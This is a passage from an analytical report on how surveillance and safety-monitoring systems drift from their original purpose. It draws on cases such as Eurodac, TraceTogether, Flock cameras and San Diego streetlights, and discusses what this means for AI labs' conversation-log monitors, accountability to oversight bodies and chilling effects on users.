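Police have made little use of their access so far. eu-LISA's *Eurodac Annual Statistics 2025* counts 1,103 searches by national police and Europol in 2025, less than 0.1% of the system's traffic. Police searches therefore don't dominate Eurodac the way burglary traces came to dominate the Danish DNA database. But each search can expose anyone whose fingerprints are among the 7.1 million sets stored, and the number of searches is low partly because of strict conditions that the 2024 law relaxes.

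Eurodac does not fit Koops's definition of function creep well, because legislators debated and voted on each change, so the changes were not imperceptible. Its purpose has still drifted considerably, and the people most affected could neither vote on the changes nor refuse to give their fingerprints.

### An old power overrides a promise: TraceTogether

Singapore launched TraceTogether in March 2020 to trace people who had been near a Covid-19 patient. An app or small token used Bluetooth to record which other devices came close. It did not record location, and it stored the data encrypted on the user's own device and deleted them after 25 days. The government also published the code. In June 2020 Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister in charge, said the data would be used only for contact tracing. Privacy worries slowed take-up at first. It rose to almost 80% of residents after such assurances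 and a decision to make the system compulsory for entering places such as malls, according to Inquirer's *Singapore admits police can access contact-tracing data*.

On 4 January 2021, a member of parliament asked whether police could use TraceTogether data. Desmond Tan, a minister of state, answered that the Criminal Procedure Code (CPC) let them obtain "any data" for criminal investigations (*Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, Tan, 2021). The next day, in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, Balakrishnan (2021) explained that section 20 of the code let police order a person to hand over a phone or token. "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier," Balakrishnan said. By then police had used the data once, in a murder investigation (Malay Mail, 2021).

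Police could obtain TraceTogether data without any change to the software or the law. The engineers had limited what TraceTogether collected and how long it kept the data, but the police power applied to whatever data existed. A general power to preserve evidence had the same effect on OpenAI's chat logs. Any operator who promises to use data for only one purpose faces the same risk unless a law backs the promise.

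Balakrishnan argued that police can obtain phone and bank records in the same way, and that it would be unreasonable to put any data out of their reach when lives are at stake. That is a good argument for using the data in murder cases, but a weaker answer to people who had accepted the token because of a different promise. Under the German re-collection test, police would have had to show that they could lawfully have gathered records of everyone's close contacts to solve crimes, which would be very hard.

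On 8 January, in *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), the Smart Nation and Digital Government Office acknowledged "our error" and promised a law. The government introduced the bill on 1 February under an urgent procedure, and Parliament passed it the next day. The Parliament of Singapore's *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) limited use of the data to contact tracing, except in investigations and trials for seven categories of serious offence, such as murder and terrorism. It also covered data that people had already handed over.

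The law confirmed the secondary use but narrowed it, because section 20 had covered all criminal investigations. In a speech published by the Workers' Party (2021), an opposition MP asked why the government had gone months without correcting the assurances. New Zealand went further than Singapore, with a bill that made it an offence to use contact-tracing information for any other purpose, according to Koi Tū, a research centre in Auckland.

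### Sharing lets outsiders in: Flock

A monitor can also acquire new purposes because its operator shares access with other organisations. American intelligence, for example, used UN weapons inspections in Iraq for its own spying. Flock Safety's number-plate cameras are a much larger example. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) estimates that 80,000 to 100,000 of these devices make more than 20 billion scans a month for over 5,000 police agencies, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site.

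Towns usually buy license plate cameras to find stolen cars and wanted or missing people. A police department can then let other departments search its camera records, often in return for access to theirs. The number of officers who can search one town's records may grow from dozens to many thousands without a new camera or a council vote.

In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had run Flock searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal deportation agency, which had no contract with the company. That month a Texas sheriff's officer searched cameras across the country for a woman who had self-administered an abortion. The sheriff said her family feared for her safety, but records released later showed deputies had opened a death investigation.

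Some of the cameras were in Illinois, where state law has barred police since January 2024 from sharing plate data for immigration enforcement or for investigations of abortions that are legal there. In August 2025 the Illinois secretary of state announced that an audit had found Flock giving the federal border agency access to Illinois data. Flock said it had been running pilot programmes with federal agencies and had paused them.

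Officers also use the network for much smaller matters. In *Mass Surveillance for… Loud Music?*, the digital-rights group EFF analysed millions of police searches and found that some were for noise complaints, background checks and confirming that pupils lived in a school's district. Hardly anyone would build a national camera network for these purposes, but officers who already have one can use it for them at almost no cost.

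Flock responded with new features, including filters that flag banned terms in the reason an officer gives for a search. EFF doubts that features can make such a network safe. Filters like these should stop careless misuse, but an officer who types "investigation" will get past them.

States have reacted unevenly. Since July 2025, Virginia has restricted the purposes for which police may use plate readers and required them to delete most data after 21 days. California's legislature passed a 60-day limit, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. The ACLU published a model bill in February 2026, and in September its policy counsel Chad Marlow told a Senate subcommittee that the best protection would be a total ban on the readers.

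Local councils can stop paying for Flock's license plate readers. Nearly 50 cities declined to approve or fund Flock contracts within a year, according to the ACLU analyst Stanley, who adds that Flock's revised terms make it harder for customers to leave. Evanston, Illinois, ordered the company to shut down 19 readers because the network violated state privacy law. Techdirt reported that Flock reinstalled the 18 stationary readers in September 2025, apparently without permission, and that the city sent a cease-and-desist order.

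### A traffic sensor becomes evidence: San Diego

In December 2016, San Diego's city council approved a $30 million project to put energy-saving lamps and thousands of sensors on its streetlights. Officials presented the sensors as a way to analyse traffic and the environment. The sensors also contained cameras and microphones. According to Irani, the council approved them with little investigation.

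Police first used the video in August 2018, in a homicide case. They wrote their own policy for using it, and by the middle of 2020 they had used the footage in more than 200 investigations, including some into that summer's protests against police violence. The city did not hold public meetings about the sensors until 2019, when the sensors were already in place.

San Diego made this possible by buying devices that recorded video. A device that only counted cars would have served the traffic engineers but been nearly useless to detectives. Irani objects that the devices could gather sound and images "just in case a future system could use it". Officials said that the system deleted the footage after five days, but police could keep whatever they copied for a case.

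In September 2020, Mayor Kevin Faulconer ordered the sensors switched off until the city had rules for surveillance technology. The council adopted such rules in 2022, and in August 2023 it approved up to 500 new streetlight cameras with Flock number-plate readers, this time openly for police use. Policing had become the main reason to have the cameras, although nobody had proposed that purpose to the council in 2016. The council was much better informed when it made the second decision, but by then it was judging a tool that detectives already relied on.

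### The overseer gets a new mandate: CAISI and the UK institute

An overseer's purpose can change while its access to information stays the same. The US government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within NIST, the federal standards agency. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, so it could test them for dangers.

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said that its standards would no longer limit innovators. CAISI still tests models for risks such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Its new tasks include assessing foreign AI systems and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. That September, it published an evaluation comparing models from DeepSeek,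 a Chinese company, with American models on security, cost and performance.

A lab that gives CAISI early access therefore gives it to an organisation that is also supposed to help American companies compete. A damaging finding about an American model could now make that part of CAISI's job harder, which was not true of its predecessor. This doesn't show that CAISI tests American models less strictly, and the labs cooperate voluntarily, so they can withdraw.

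Britain made a smaller change in the other direction. In February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and it created a team to study criminal uses of AI jointly with the Home Office (the interior ministry). The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks. The risk was that people worried about bias would go on assuming a government body was looking for it.

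### Drift without a new purpose

In all five cases, someone used a monitor, or the access it depends on, for a new purpose. The legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi describes two other kinds of drift in Verfassungsblog's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), based on a study of Swedish surveillance law from 1945 to 2013. In both, the stated purpose can stay the same, so people who watch only for new purposes will miss them.

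"Altered affordances" are changes in what the technology lets its users do. In the 1960s, records of telephone calls showed Swedish police which numbers someone had dialled from a landline. Similar records for a mobile phone can now show where its owner is minute by minute, and software can analyse them in bulk. Yet Naarttijärvi found that legislators kept repeating, almost word for word, the old assessment that such records were much less sensitive than the calls themselves.

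AI makes scope drift more likely. People could once review only a small sample of the million conversations a company had stored to catch misuse. A language model can read them all and judge each writer's mood, health or politics. This is much more intrusive, even if the log and its stated purpose haven't changed.

A "safeguard rollback" weakens the limits on a monitoring system without changing its purpose. In 2008, Sweden let its signals-intelligence agency, the FRA, tap cables that cross the border. After a public backlash, the government stopped the police and the security service from directing the collection. In 2013, legislators let both direct it, on condition that they received no intelligence connected to ongoing criminal investigations. The government later called this condition impractical, because the FRA would have had to stop reporting on a terrorist plot as soon as suspicion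 was strong enough to open an investigation. In 2019, a weaker rule replaced it, which lets the police and the security service receive the intelligence but not use it in criminal investigations.

Each of these arguments was reasonable. But a safeguard that works will always prevent some useful searches, which its critics can then cite as a reason to remove it. Naarttijärvi also notes that rollbacks tend to be intricate and technical, so they attract less attention than new powers.

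The Eurodac reform of 2024 contains all three kinds of change. It added purposes, made the database more powerful by including facial images, and relaxed the conditions for police searches. Police no longer have to stop if they first find a match in another database.

### Is drift inevitable?

The ACLU of Maine writes that mass surveillance "always expands" beyond its original justification, and Irani makes a similar claim about sensors like San Diego's. If they are right, the only real protection is not to build the system, as Marlow advises for plate readers.

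Dahl and Sætnan explain drift by what particular people do. Their 2009 study, as Bøge and Lauritsen describe it, gives three causes: users are creative, surveillance technologies are open to more than one interpretation, and the "moral terrain" shifts after installation, so uses that once seemed wrong come to seem normal.

This account fits the cases well. The police on Bornholm, the detectives in San Diego and the Texas officer all found uses for systems that other people had bought or approved for something else. Views about the acceptable uses of Eurodac changed between 2012, when the Commission called police access incompatible, and 2024. In each case, some person or body could have chosen differently.

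Bøge and Lauritsen add that drift can take a lot of work. In May 2005, seven countries signed a treaty in Prüm, Germany, to let their police search one another's DNA databases. Parts of the treaty became EU law in 2008. The network was due by August 2011 but was still only partly working five years later. Some countries had no database, many had incompatible software, and partial matches between different kinds of DNA profile threatened to produce false positives. These obstacles only delayed the project. No government had decided against it, and in 2024 the EU extended the network to facial images.

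Sweden offers a better test of whether expansion is automatic, because two official committees there rejected an extension even after a prime minister was murdered. A 1973 law allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected foreign terrorists whom Sweden could not deport, usually no more than three people a year. After Prime Minister Olof Palme's murder in 1986, a parliamentary committee considered extending the law to citizens. It concluded in 1988 that further exceptions were "out of the question". A second committee rejected wider powers the following year, although it acknowledged that terrorism remained frequent.

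The refusal lasted until 2007. After the attacks in New York, Madrid and London, the government gave the security service broader powers of preventive surveillance. It argued that these powers had a precedent in the law on foreigners awaiting deportation, which the 1988 committee had defended as an exception that must not spread.

Monitoring systems do not always expand in scope. New Zealand moved to forbid other uses of its contact-tracing records in advance, and Singapore narrowed its police's access to such records. Even the 2013 Eurodac law, which gave police access to the database, shortened storage for irregular border crossers by six months. The well-known cases are a biased sample because researchers and journalists write about systems that changed and rarely about those that kept to their purpose, and nobody knows what share of systems drift.

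Still, expansion is more likely than not. Supporters of a wider use can try again after losing, as the Commission did with Eurodac within two years, so opponents have to defeat every attempt. Deletion is the main exception, because a later government cannot reuse a TraceTogether record that a phone erased after 25 days.

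## How accountability weakens when one system serves several aims

Accountability can weaken when a monitor gains a new purpose, even if everyone involved acts in good faith. The new purpose usually brings a new user, and often another overseer, but each overseer may look at only one use of the monitor. The operator may replace the original reason for running it with another. Staff may put their effort into whatever their managers can measure, and the stated purpose may become so broad that any use fits it.

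### Most records already have several uses

The 2025 survey by Chappidi and colleagues gives some idea of how common purpose stacking is. They recruited 400 professionals with experience in software development through Prolific, an online platform for finding research participants. They then gave the full survey to people who said they worked with or managed algorithmic systems, stopping at 100. The respondents came from 21 countries and mostly had five years' experience or less. Of these, 87% said their organisation automatically recorded information about its system. They could give several reasons for keeping records:

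| Reason for keeping records | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Check that it works correctly, or find faults | 65% |
| Provide support | 53% |
| Check that people use it appropriately | 51% |
| Monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Comply with laws and regulations | 31% |

These shares add up to 321%, so respondents chose more than three reasons on average. Almost as many organisations used their records to monitor staff as to check for appropriate use.

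Only 18% of respondents agreed that the potential for data reuse was a concern in their record-keeping. Chappidi and colleagues suggest that practitioners may lack the information or support to think critically about their records. It could also mean that some organisations control reuse well, or that people who already use a record for several purposes don't think of another as reuse. The survey can't show which explanation is right, since it relied on self-reports from a small online sample and questioned the people who run the systems rather than the people in the records.

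In the same survey, only 11% of respondents said that an outside organisation had ever queried or challenged their records. Such questioning is the second step in Bovens's model of accountability.

### Split forums

Bovens describes a "problem of many eyes". A public organisation may have to answer to politicians, courts, auditors, professional bodies and interest groups, which want different information and judge the organisation by different criteria. The operator of a monitor with several purposes is in much the same position.

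Suppose an AI lab uses one log of chatbot conversations to catch misuse, produce usage statistics and investigate its own staff. A works council (a body that represents employees) asks whether managers are reading staff conversations. A government testing institute asks whether the misuse classifier catches requests for help with weapons. The lab's executives ask whether the statistics are worth their cost. All three may rightly be satisfied without anyone asking whether the log as a whole justifies the intrusion on privacy. A data-protection authority comes closest to judging the whole log, because it can examine every use of personal data. But it may not be able to tell how well the classifier works, and it has no authority over records that contain no personal data.

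The split affects every step of the accountability relationship. The lab writes a different account for each forum, and each forum asks only about matters within its remit. Any consequences also apply to only one use. If the works council wins its case, managers lose access to the log, but the lab still keeps it.

An operator could also weaken accountability deliberately. *The Challenge of Multiple Accountability* (Schillemans and Bovens, 2011) quotes the political scientist Robert Keohane, who observed that in a democracy it is hard to openly refuse to answer to the public. He suggested that it may be cleverer to "multiply the number of principals to whom one is responsible" until accountability erodes in practice. An operator with many overseers can look for the most sympathetic one and use its approval against the others.

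Having many overseers can also harm an organisation that tries to satisfy them all. Koppell (2005), in *Pathologies of Accountability*, calls this "multiple accountabilities disorder". Koppell distinguishes five meanings of accountability: transparency (revealing what you did), liability (facing consequences for it), controllability (doing what your superiors want), responsibility (following the rules) and responsiveness (meeting the needs of those you serve). An organisation that tries to be accountable in all these senses may swing between them and end up "pleasing no one while trying to please everyone". Koppell's case study is ICANN, the body that administers the internet's address directory, whose leaders struggled with conflicting expectations in its first four years.

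A monitor could shift between aims in the same way. Suppose a lab has to decide how suspicious a conversation must look before the monitor flags it. Safety staff want a low threshold so that the monitor misses little, while product staff want a high one because customers leave when the lab wrongly suspends them. The lab lowers the threshold after an incident and raises it again after a wave of complaints. Whenever someone asks why the monitor missed something or flagged an innocent customer, the lab can truthfully answer that it was meeting another legitimate demand.

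The trouble seems to come more from conflicting demands than from the number of overseers, or "forums", making them. Schillemans, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Conflictual Accountability*, surveyed the heads of government agencies in seven countries and received 496 complete responses. Almost all felt accountable to many forums, but only about half thought those forums held conflicting views of what the agency should do. Aleksovska and Schillemans (2022), in *Dissecting multiple accountabilities*, presented 270 Dutch regulators with realistic scenarios. Both the number of forums and conflict between their demands affected how likely the regulators were to seek help or procrastinate, but conflict had the stronger effect. This suggests that adding a second purpose to a monitor would do much less damage if it needs the same things from the monitor as the first than if it needs the opposite.

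### Shifting justification

An operator with several purposes can also keep a monitor running after the original reason for it has faded. The following figures are invented to illustrate this. A monitor costs 10 a year to run, in any unit you like, and produces three kinds of benefit:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 6 | 1 |
| Analytics | 5 | 10 |
| Deterrence | 2 | 2 |
| Total benefit | 13 | 13 |
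| Cost | 10 | 10 |

In the first year, the monitor's safety benefit alone doesn't justify its cost, but the combined benefit of its three purposes does. The operator truthfully tells users that it reads their conversations for safety, and they accept this. By the second year, people who misuse the service have learned to avoid the monitor, while the analytics team has found more uses for the data. The total benefit is still 13, so an annual review of the total alone will show no change.

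But the operator no longer needs the safety benefits to justify running the monitor. Without them, the first year's benefits would have been 7, and the operator would have shut the monitor down. In the second year they would be 12, enough to keep it open even if it caught no misuse. The operator has therefore lost most of its financial reason to repair the safety function, or even to find out that it is failing.

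The operator is right to add up the benefits when deciding whether to run the system. But the users accepted the intrusion in exchange for 6 units of safety and now get 1, while most of the benefit goes to the company's product team. They might have accepted a monitor for analytics too, but nobody asked them. The sums also leave out the burden of the intrusion on users, because the 10 covers only what the operator pays.

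Purpose stacking also makes the monitor harder to argue against. If a critic shows that it no longer catches much misuse, its defenders will say it is vital to the product, and if a critic objects to the analytics, they will say the log is there for safety. Both answers may be true. To get the monitor shut down, critics would have to rebut all its justifications at once, possibly in different forums.

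### Effort moves to what managers can measure

The safety benefit in that example fell because offenders adapted, but it can also fall because the people who run the monitor give safety less attention. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a standard economic model of this problem, in which an employer wants a worker to do several things but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the exam and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

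In a simple version of the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task (task 1) and an unmeasured one (task 2). The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus *α* for each unit of measured output. If the worker does some of both tasks, the best bonus is:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*² × (*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. The *C* terms describe how the worker's personal cost of effort rises. The ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The numerator is the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the bonus when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) and the measurement is noisy (*σ*²).

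Suppose one team at an AI lab runs a monitor for both safety and product metrics. The team's managers can easily count the reports it delivers to the product department, but they can't count the misuse the monitor missed, because nobody knows about it. Say an extra hour of product work is worth 3 units to the lab and displaces half an hour of looking for missed misuse, which is worth 8 units an hour. The net value of the extra hour is then 3 − 8 × 0.5 = −1, so the lab would lose by rewarding product work, even though that work is useful in itself.

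Holmstrom and Milgrom's main result is that an employer should reward a task less when other tasks competing for the same attention are harder to measure. If an essential task goes unmeasured and workers can freely shift effort between it and a measured one, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus. This result relies on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and are willing to divide it as the employer asks.

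If a lab tries to solve the problem by measuring safety too, for example by counting flags, a team can raise the count by flagging more harmless conversations, and the count still leaves out what the monitor missed. Holmstrom and Milgrom instead suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another. A lab could let a product team and a safety team use the same log but reward them differently. The two teams would still compete for engineers and computing power, though, and the product team would have better numbers to show.

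In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) studied 126 workers in five Chinese factories that made products such as clocks and alarm devices. During some periods they offered workers bonuses for quantity, worth roughly 40% of base pay. The managers inspected quality only lightly and didn't identify who had made a faulty item, so the researchers secretly hired inspectors who did. With the bonus, hourly output rose by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4%. Among workers with a flat hourly base wage, the defect rate rose by 97%. Among those already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7%, and the increase in defects was not statistically significant.

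Earlier evidence was mixed. In Kenya and India, for instance, performance pay for teachers improved the results it rewarded without harming those it didn't. Hong and colleagues argue that in most earlier studies employers could see the unrewarded work, so workers had reason to keep it up. If they are right, a monitoring team is most likely to neglect safety when nobody independently checks what its monitor misses. We can't infer from the factory results how large the effect would be among engineers.

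Records can also become unreliable. One respondent to the survey by Chappidi and colleagues described people making mass changes to information to meet their performance targets, then changing it back after the audit.

### When nothing counts as a breach

Oversight bodies judge a monitor largely by its stated purpose, so broad wording can leave an auditor with nothing to test. An auditor might examine 200 searches of a chat log, for example. If the stated purpose is "finding accounts that seek help with malware or weapons", the auditor might conclude that 30 of the searches don't fit, such as a salesperson's search for what a large customer has been asking. If the purpose is "keeping our service safe and improving it", all 200 fit. The staff have done the same things, but the second audit finds no breaches. Changing the wording of a policy like Anthropic's can therefore matter as much as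 changing the software.

A broad purpose also loosens the legal limits on how much data an operator may collect and how long it may keep that data. Almost any data, however old, might help to "improve" a service. Chappidi and colleagues note that organisations may be inclined to "cast the net wide" when they start keeping records and to narrow the scope later. If they word the purpose as broadly, nobody can say when they should have narrowed the scope.

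European law offers some protection, because a label as vague as "safety" probably doesn't count as a specified purpose. Forums can also object that a use is harmful or disproportionate, even if the policy allows it. But they then have to argue about how much harm is too much. If the purpose were clear, they would only have to show that the operator had departed from it. Similarly, Bovens considers legal accountability the most unambiguous kind because courts apply detailed standards.

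Overseers without strict standards can struggle to have a visible effect. Schillemans and Bovens studied five Dutch agencies that answered both to a ministry and to a supervisory board, drawing on documents and about 90 interviews. The boards had no strict standards to apply and relied on experience and common sense, often checking the agency against its own plans. Interviewees insisted that the boards were influential but couldn't give convincing examples, and one described the oversight as a "reinforcement of what we already do". Overseers of a monitoring system are in a similar position when its operator writes its own broad purpose.

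### The case for sharing a monitor

There is also a strong case that several users make a monitor better. The most basic argument is that they make it easier to fund. In the first year of the example above, a rule that allowed only safety uses would have ended the monitor, because 6 units of safety don't justify a cost of 10, and the lab would have lost all 6. Safety work often has to compete for funds with products that make money, and a log that the product department also needs is much harder to cut.

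Regular use also keeps a system in working order. If investigators open a log only after a serious incident, it may lose data for months before anyone notices. An analyst who uses it every morning will notice the next day. Two departments that each built their own monitor would also record the same people twice and create two databases that intruders could steal.

More overseers can help too. Schillemans and Bovens draw on the idea of redundancy, which is that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts if the parts can make up for one another's failures. The political scientist Martin Landau applied this idea to government in 1969. Suppose each of three forums has a 40% chance of missing a fault in a monitor. If they work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6%.

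Evidence from the Dutch agencies supports some of this. Ministry officials described the boards as "early warning systems" and took a negative opinion from one very seriously. The boards cost less than a sixth of what the agencies' executives earned, although senior staff complained about the time they took. Different forums also brought different values to the same problem. Parliament had told the State Forest Authority not to intervene in a nature reserve, and many of the reserve's cattle and wild horses died in cold winters. The minister wanted the authority to explain the deaths, while the board accepted the policy and pressed the authority to explain it better to the public.

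Even conflict between forums may have benefits. In the seven-country survey by Schillemans and colleagues, ministries sent more senior people to meet the agencies whose forums disagreed, and both sides put more work into gathering and reading information. The survey can't show whether the disagreement caused the extra attention, since an agency that is already controversial would attract both.

### When each view holds

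The Dutch boards and ministries discussed the same topics and often read the same documents, so one could catch what the other had missed. When a monitor serves several purposes, the forums that oversee it more often look at separate uses. If only the testing institute examines the misuse classifier, the works council won't catch the classifier's faults, however diligent it is. Three forums that rely on the same report from the operator aren't independent, and all three will probably miss any fault the report omits. Adding a forum therefore helps most when it can examine the same conduct as the others and has its own source of information.

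The Dutch agencies also had a clear hierarchy of overseers. In every conflict Schillemans and Bovens found between a ministry and a board, the ministry won, which they think helps explain why having two overseers did so little harm. A board that the ministry could always overrule might become merely symbolic, but the hierarchy meant that somebody could settle disputes. A private lab's log may have no forum with the authority to decide when safety, privacy and the product conflict.

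Extra users help maintain only the parts of a monitor that they use. Product analysts and safety staff both need complete, accurate logs, and either group will complain if the logging fails. Only the safety staff need the classifier to recognise a new kind of malware request. If it fails to, the analysts' charts will look the same. Sharing a monitor therefore protects the data better than the safety function, which needs its own tests and someone whose job depends on them.

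The argument about money holds as long as the safety benefit is real. In the example, cost sharing funded 6 units of safety in the first year and only 1 in the second. If an operator reports the benefit of each purpose separately, its overseers can see that drop and ask whether users would still accept the monitor for what it now does.

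## How people respond when safety records can be used for something else

Some people who know about a monitor stop doing what it is meant to detect, and others learn to hide it. People who have done nothing wrong may also say less. When an operator adds a second purpose, all of them have a new reason to be careful, which can leave the operator with less information for the original safety purpose.

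### Deterrence and detection

A monitor can deter misuse only if people know about it, but people who know how it works can evade it. Operators who want to detect misuse therefore have reason to disclose as little as possible. Many operators compromise by announcing that they monitor and keeping the detection rules secret.

Deterrence also removes the evidence that the monitor works. Each person who gives up is one the monitor will never catch, so a successful deterrent produces a log with little in it. A failing detector produces the same log. The following figures are invented to illustrate this:

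| | Attempts at misuse | Share caught | Flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operator announces the monitor | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 900 |
| Afterwards, if most people give up | 400 | 5% | 20 | 380 |
| Afterwards, if people only hide better | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | 980 |

If most people give up, the announcement prevents 600 attempts, and the number that succeed falls by more than half. If people only hide better, it prevents none, and 80 more attempts succeed. The operator sees 20 flags in both cases and can't tell them apart from the flag count alone, because that count is the number of attempts multiplied by the share caught, and the operator knows only the product.

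The operator needs a separate estimate of one of the unknowns to tell the two cases apart. Staff could plant their own attempts and count how many the monitor catches. With 200 planted attempts, they would expect about 10 catches in the first case and 4 in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 1,000, they would expect about 50 and 20, which is a much clearer difference. But the planted attempts have to resemble what evasive users now do, or the test will overstate the monitor's catch rate.

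Sometimes a measure from outside the monitoring system is available. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 American restaurants that installed software to flag theft by staff. The theft that the software could identify fell only modestly, but weekly revenue rose by about 7%, so owners who looked only at the alerts would have badly underestimated the software's effect. But the rise in revenue doesn't show how much theft the software prevented, because waiters who knew they were being monitored may also have worked harder.

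### What readers did after the Snowden disclosures

In June 2013, Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), revealed that the agency was collecting data from large internet companies. Because the surveillance had already been running for years, researchers could isolate the effect of the public learning about it. They looked for a "chilling effect", in which people avoid lawful activities because someone may be watching.

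Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs, car bombs and the Taliban. The articles matched a list of terrorism-related keywords that the Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. Together they received over 81 million views in the 32 months from January 2012 to August 2014. Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the disclosures and another to the months after:

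*Views* = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × *month* + *β*₂ × *after* + *β*₃ × *months since June 2013*

Here *β*₀ is the starting level and *β*₁ is the monthly growth before the disclosures. The term *after* is 0 before June 2013 and 1 from then on, so *β*₂ measures the sudden rise or fall and *β*₃ measures the change in the monthly trend.

The model showed an immediate fall in views of about 30%. Without the article on Hamas, whose traffic rose sharply during two wars in Gaza, the fall was just under 25%, and the trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. But traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole fell by 15% in the same month, which leaves a difference of about 10 percentage points that surveillance might explain.

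Penney also compared the 30 articles that raised the most privacy concerns with articles on less sensitive subjects. Traffic to the sensitive group fell by about 26%, while traffic to articles about infrastructure, such as bridges and airports, fell by only 2%. Articles about security agencies are a less convincing comparison. Their traffic fell by about 19% in the first model, a result Penney calls statistically insignificant in the text but marks as significant in the table. After correcting for how each month's traffic resembles the last, the fall was 7% and not significant.

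The main weakness is the lack of a true control group, since the news affected everyone. A reviewer in The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) also pointed out that the article counts covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones. That could explain some of the long decline after June 2013, but it poorly explains a sudden drop in one month. The evidence is therefore better for an immediate chill than for a lasting one.

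Marthews and Tucker (2015), in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, looked for the same effect in Google searches. They followed 282 search terms in 11 countries through 2013 and asked almost 6,000 people to rate how likely each term was to get them into trouble. Searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by roughly 10% relative to other searches, though Penney, citing the same research, gives 5%. They found no effect when they repeated the test with the same date in 2012, so the season doesn't explain the fall.

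Outside the United States, people also made fewer searches that might embarrass them in front of a friend. Friends had not gained access to anyone's searches, so users seem to have become more cautious in general than the news warranted.

Google publishes search volume only as an index from 0 to 100, adjusted for total searches, so Marthews and Tucker couldn't count the missing searches. A term's index can also fall simply because people search more for other things.

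Another study, *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden*, found much less change in American web use, including Bing searches, from May 2013 to January 2014. Interest in privacy rose briefly, then fell even though media coverage continued. Use of Tor, a tool for browsing anonymously, rose by up to 10%, but the increase was significant only in the third to fifth weeks.

These results conflict less than they seem to. The Bing study measured whether people sought information about privacy or took steps to protect it, whereas Penney measured whether they avoided a sensitive subject. Avoiding an article takes no effort or technical skill, so it may be how most people react. The loss is also hard to see because, unlike installing Tor, deciding not to read about car bombs leaves no trace.

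People's own accounts suggest the same thing, although they can't prove it. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2015), 22% of American adults said they had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the disclosures. Firmer proof is scarce because, as the legal scholar Daniel Solove explains in a passage Penney quotes, nobody can know for certain what people would have said or done without the surveillance.

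Almost all the behaviour these studies measured was lawful. The people who read about nuclear enrichment are mostly students and newspaper readers. Publicising a monitor can therefore make its log less informative, because it can drive away innocent people as well as guilty ones, and the operator can't tell from the log which of them left.

### Monitoring at work

Employers often hope monitoring will improve people's work as well as their behavior. In *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*, Ravid, White and colleagues (2023) combined 94 samples covering 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance (the average correlation was −0.01), and it was associated with slightly more stress (0.11). Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more transparent and less invasive.

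An earlier version, *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, reported that monitoring without an explicit purpose was not associated with better performance. This fits the argument for telling people what a monitor is for, but it doesn't show that adding a second purpose makes their work worse.

The study's main weakness for this question is that it averages many kinds of monitoring and work, and mostly measures performance. If an employer installs a monitor to stop theft, theft may fall without any rise in output, and that success would not show up in the average. The restaurant study suggests that targeted monitoring of specific misconduct can work well.

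### What users of AI have said so far

Research on people who talk to AI systems is recent and consists mainly of small self-report studies. In *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026), nine participants worried that the government could see conversations about subjects such as abortion. Some feared that the system could flag them as criminals because of a keyword or their location. These women were asking for health information, and no one had accused them of misuse.

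*Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) found similar worries among people with AI partners. Seven were concerned about how platforms monitored and used their data, including for moderation and sale. One feared "being reported" for expressing political dissatisfaction. Another described shopping recommendations that reflected recent chats with an AI partner. Users may see both safety checks and advertisements as signs that someone is reading their chats.

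In *Fast-Food Intimacy* (2026), a Chinese user of an AI boyfriend on the social app Soul described another response: "I found ways to avoid banned words." This is a small example of the third row of the table. The user kept having the same kind of conversation, but a filter that counted banned words would have recorded an improvement.

None of these studies can show how many people withhold questions, or whether those questions would have mattered for safety. To find out, researchers would need traffic data like Penney's, but from before and after an AI company publicly changed its monitoring. They would also have to separate users who stopped asking from users who switched to another company's model.

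### Aviation reports that the regulator doesn't receive

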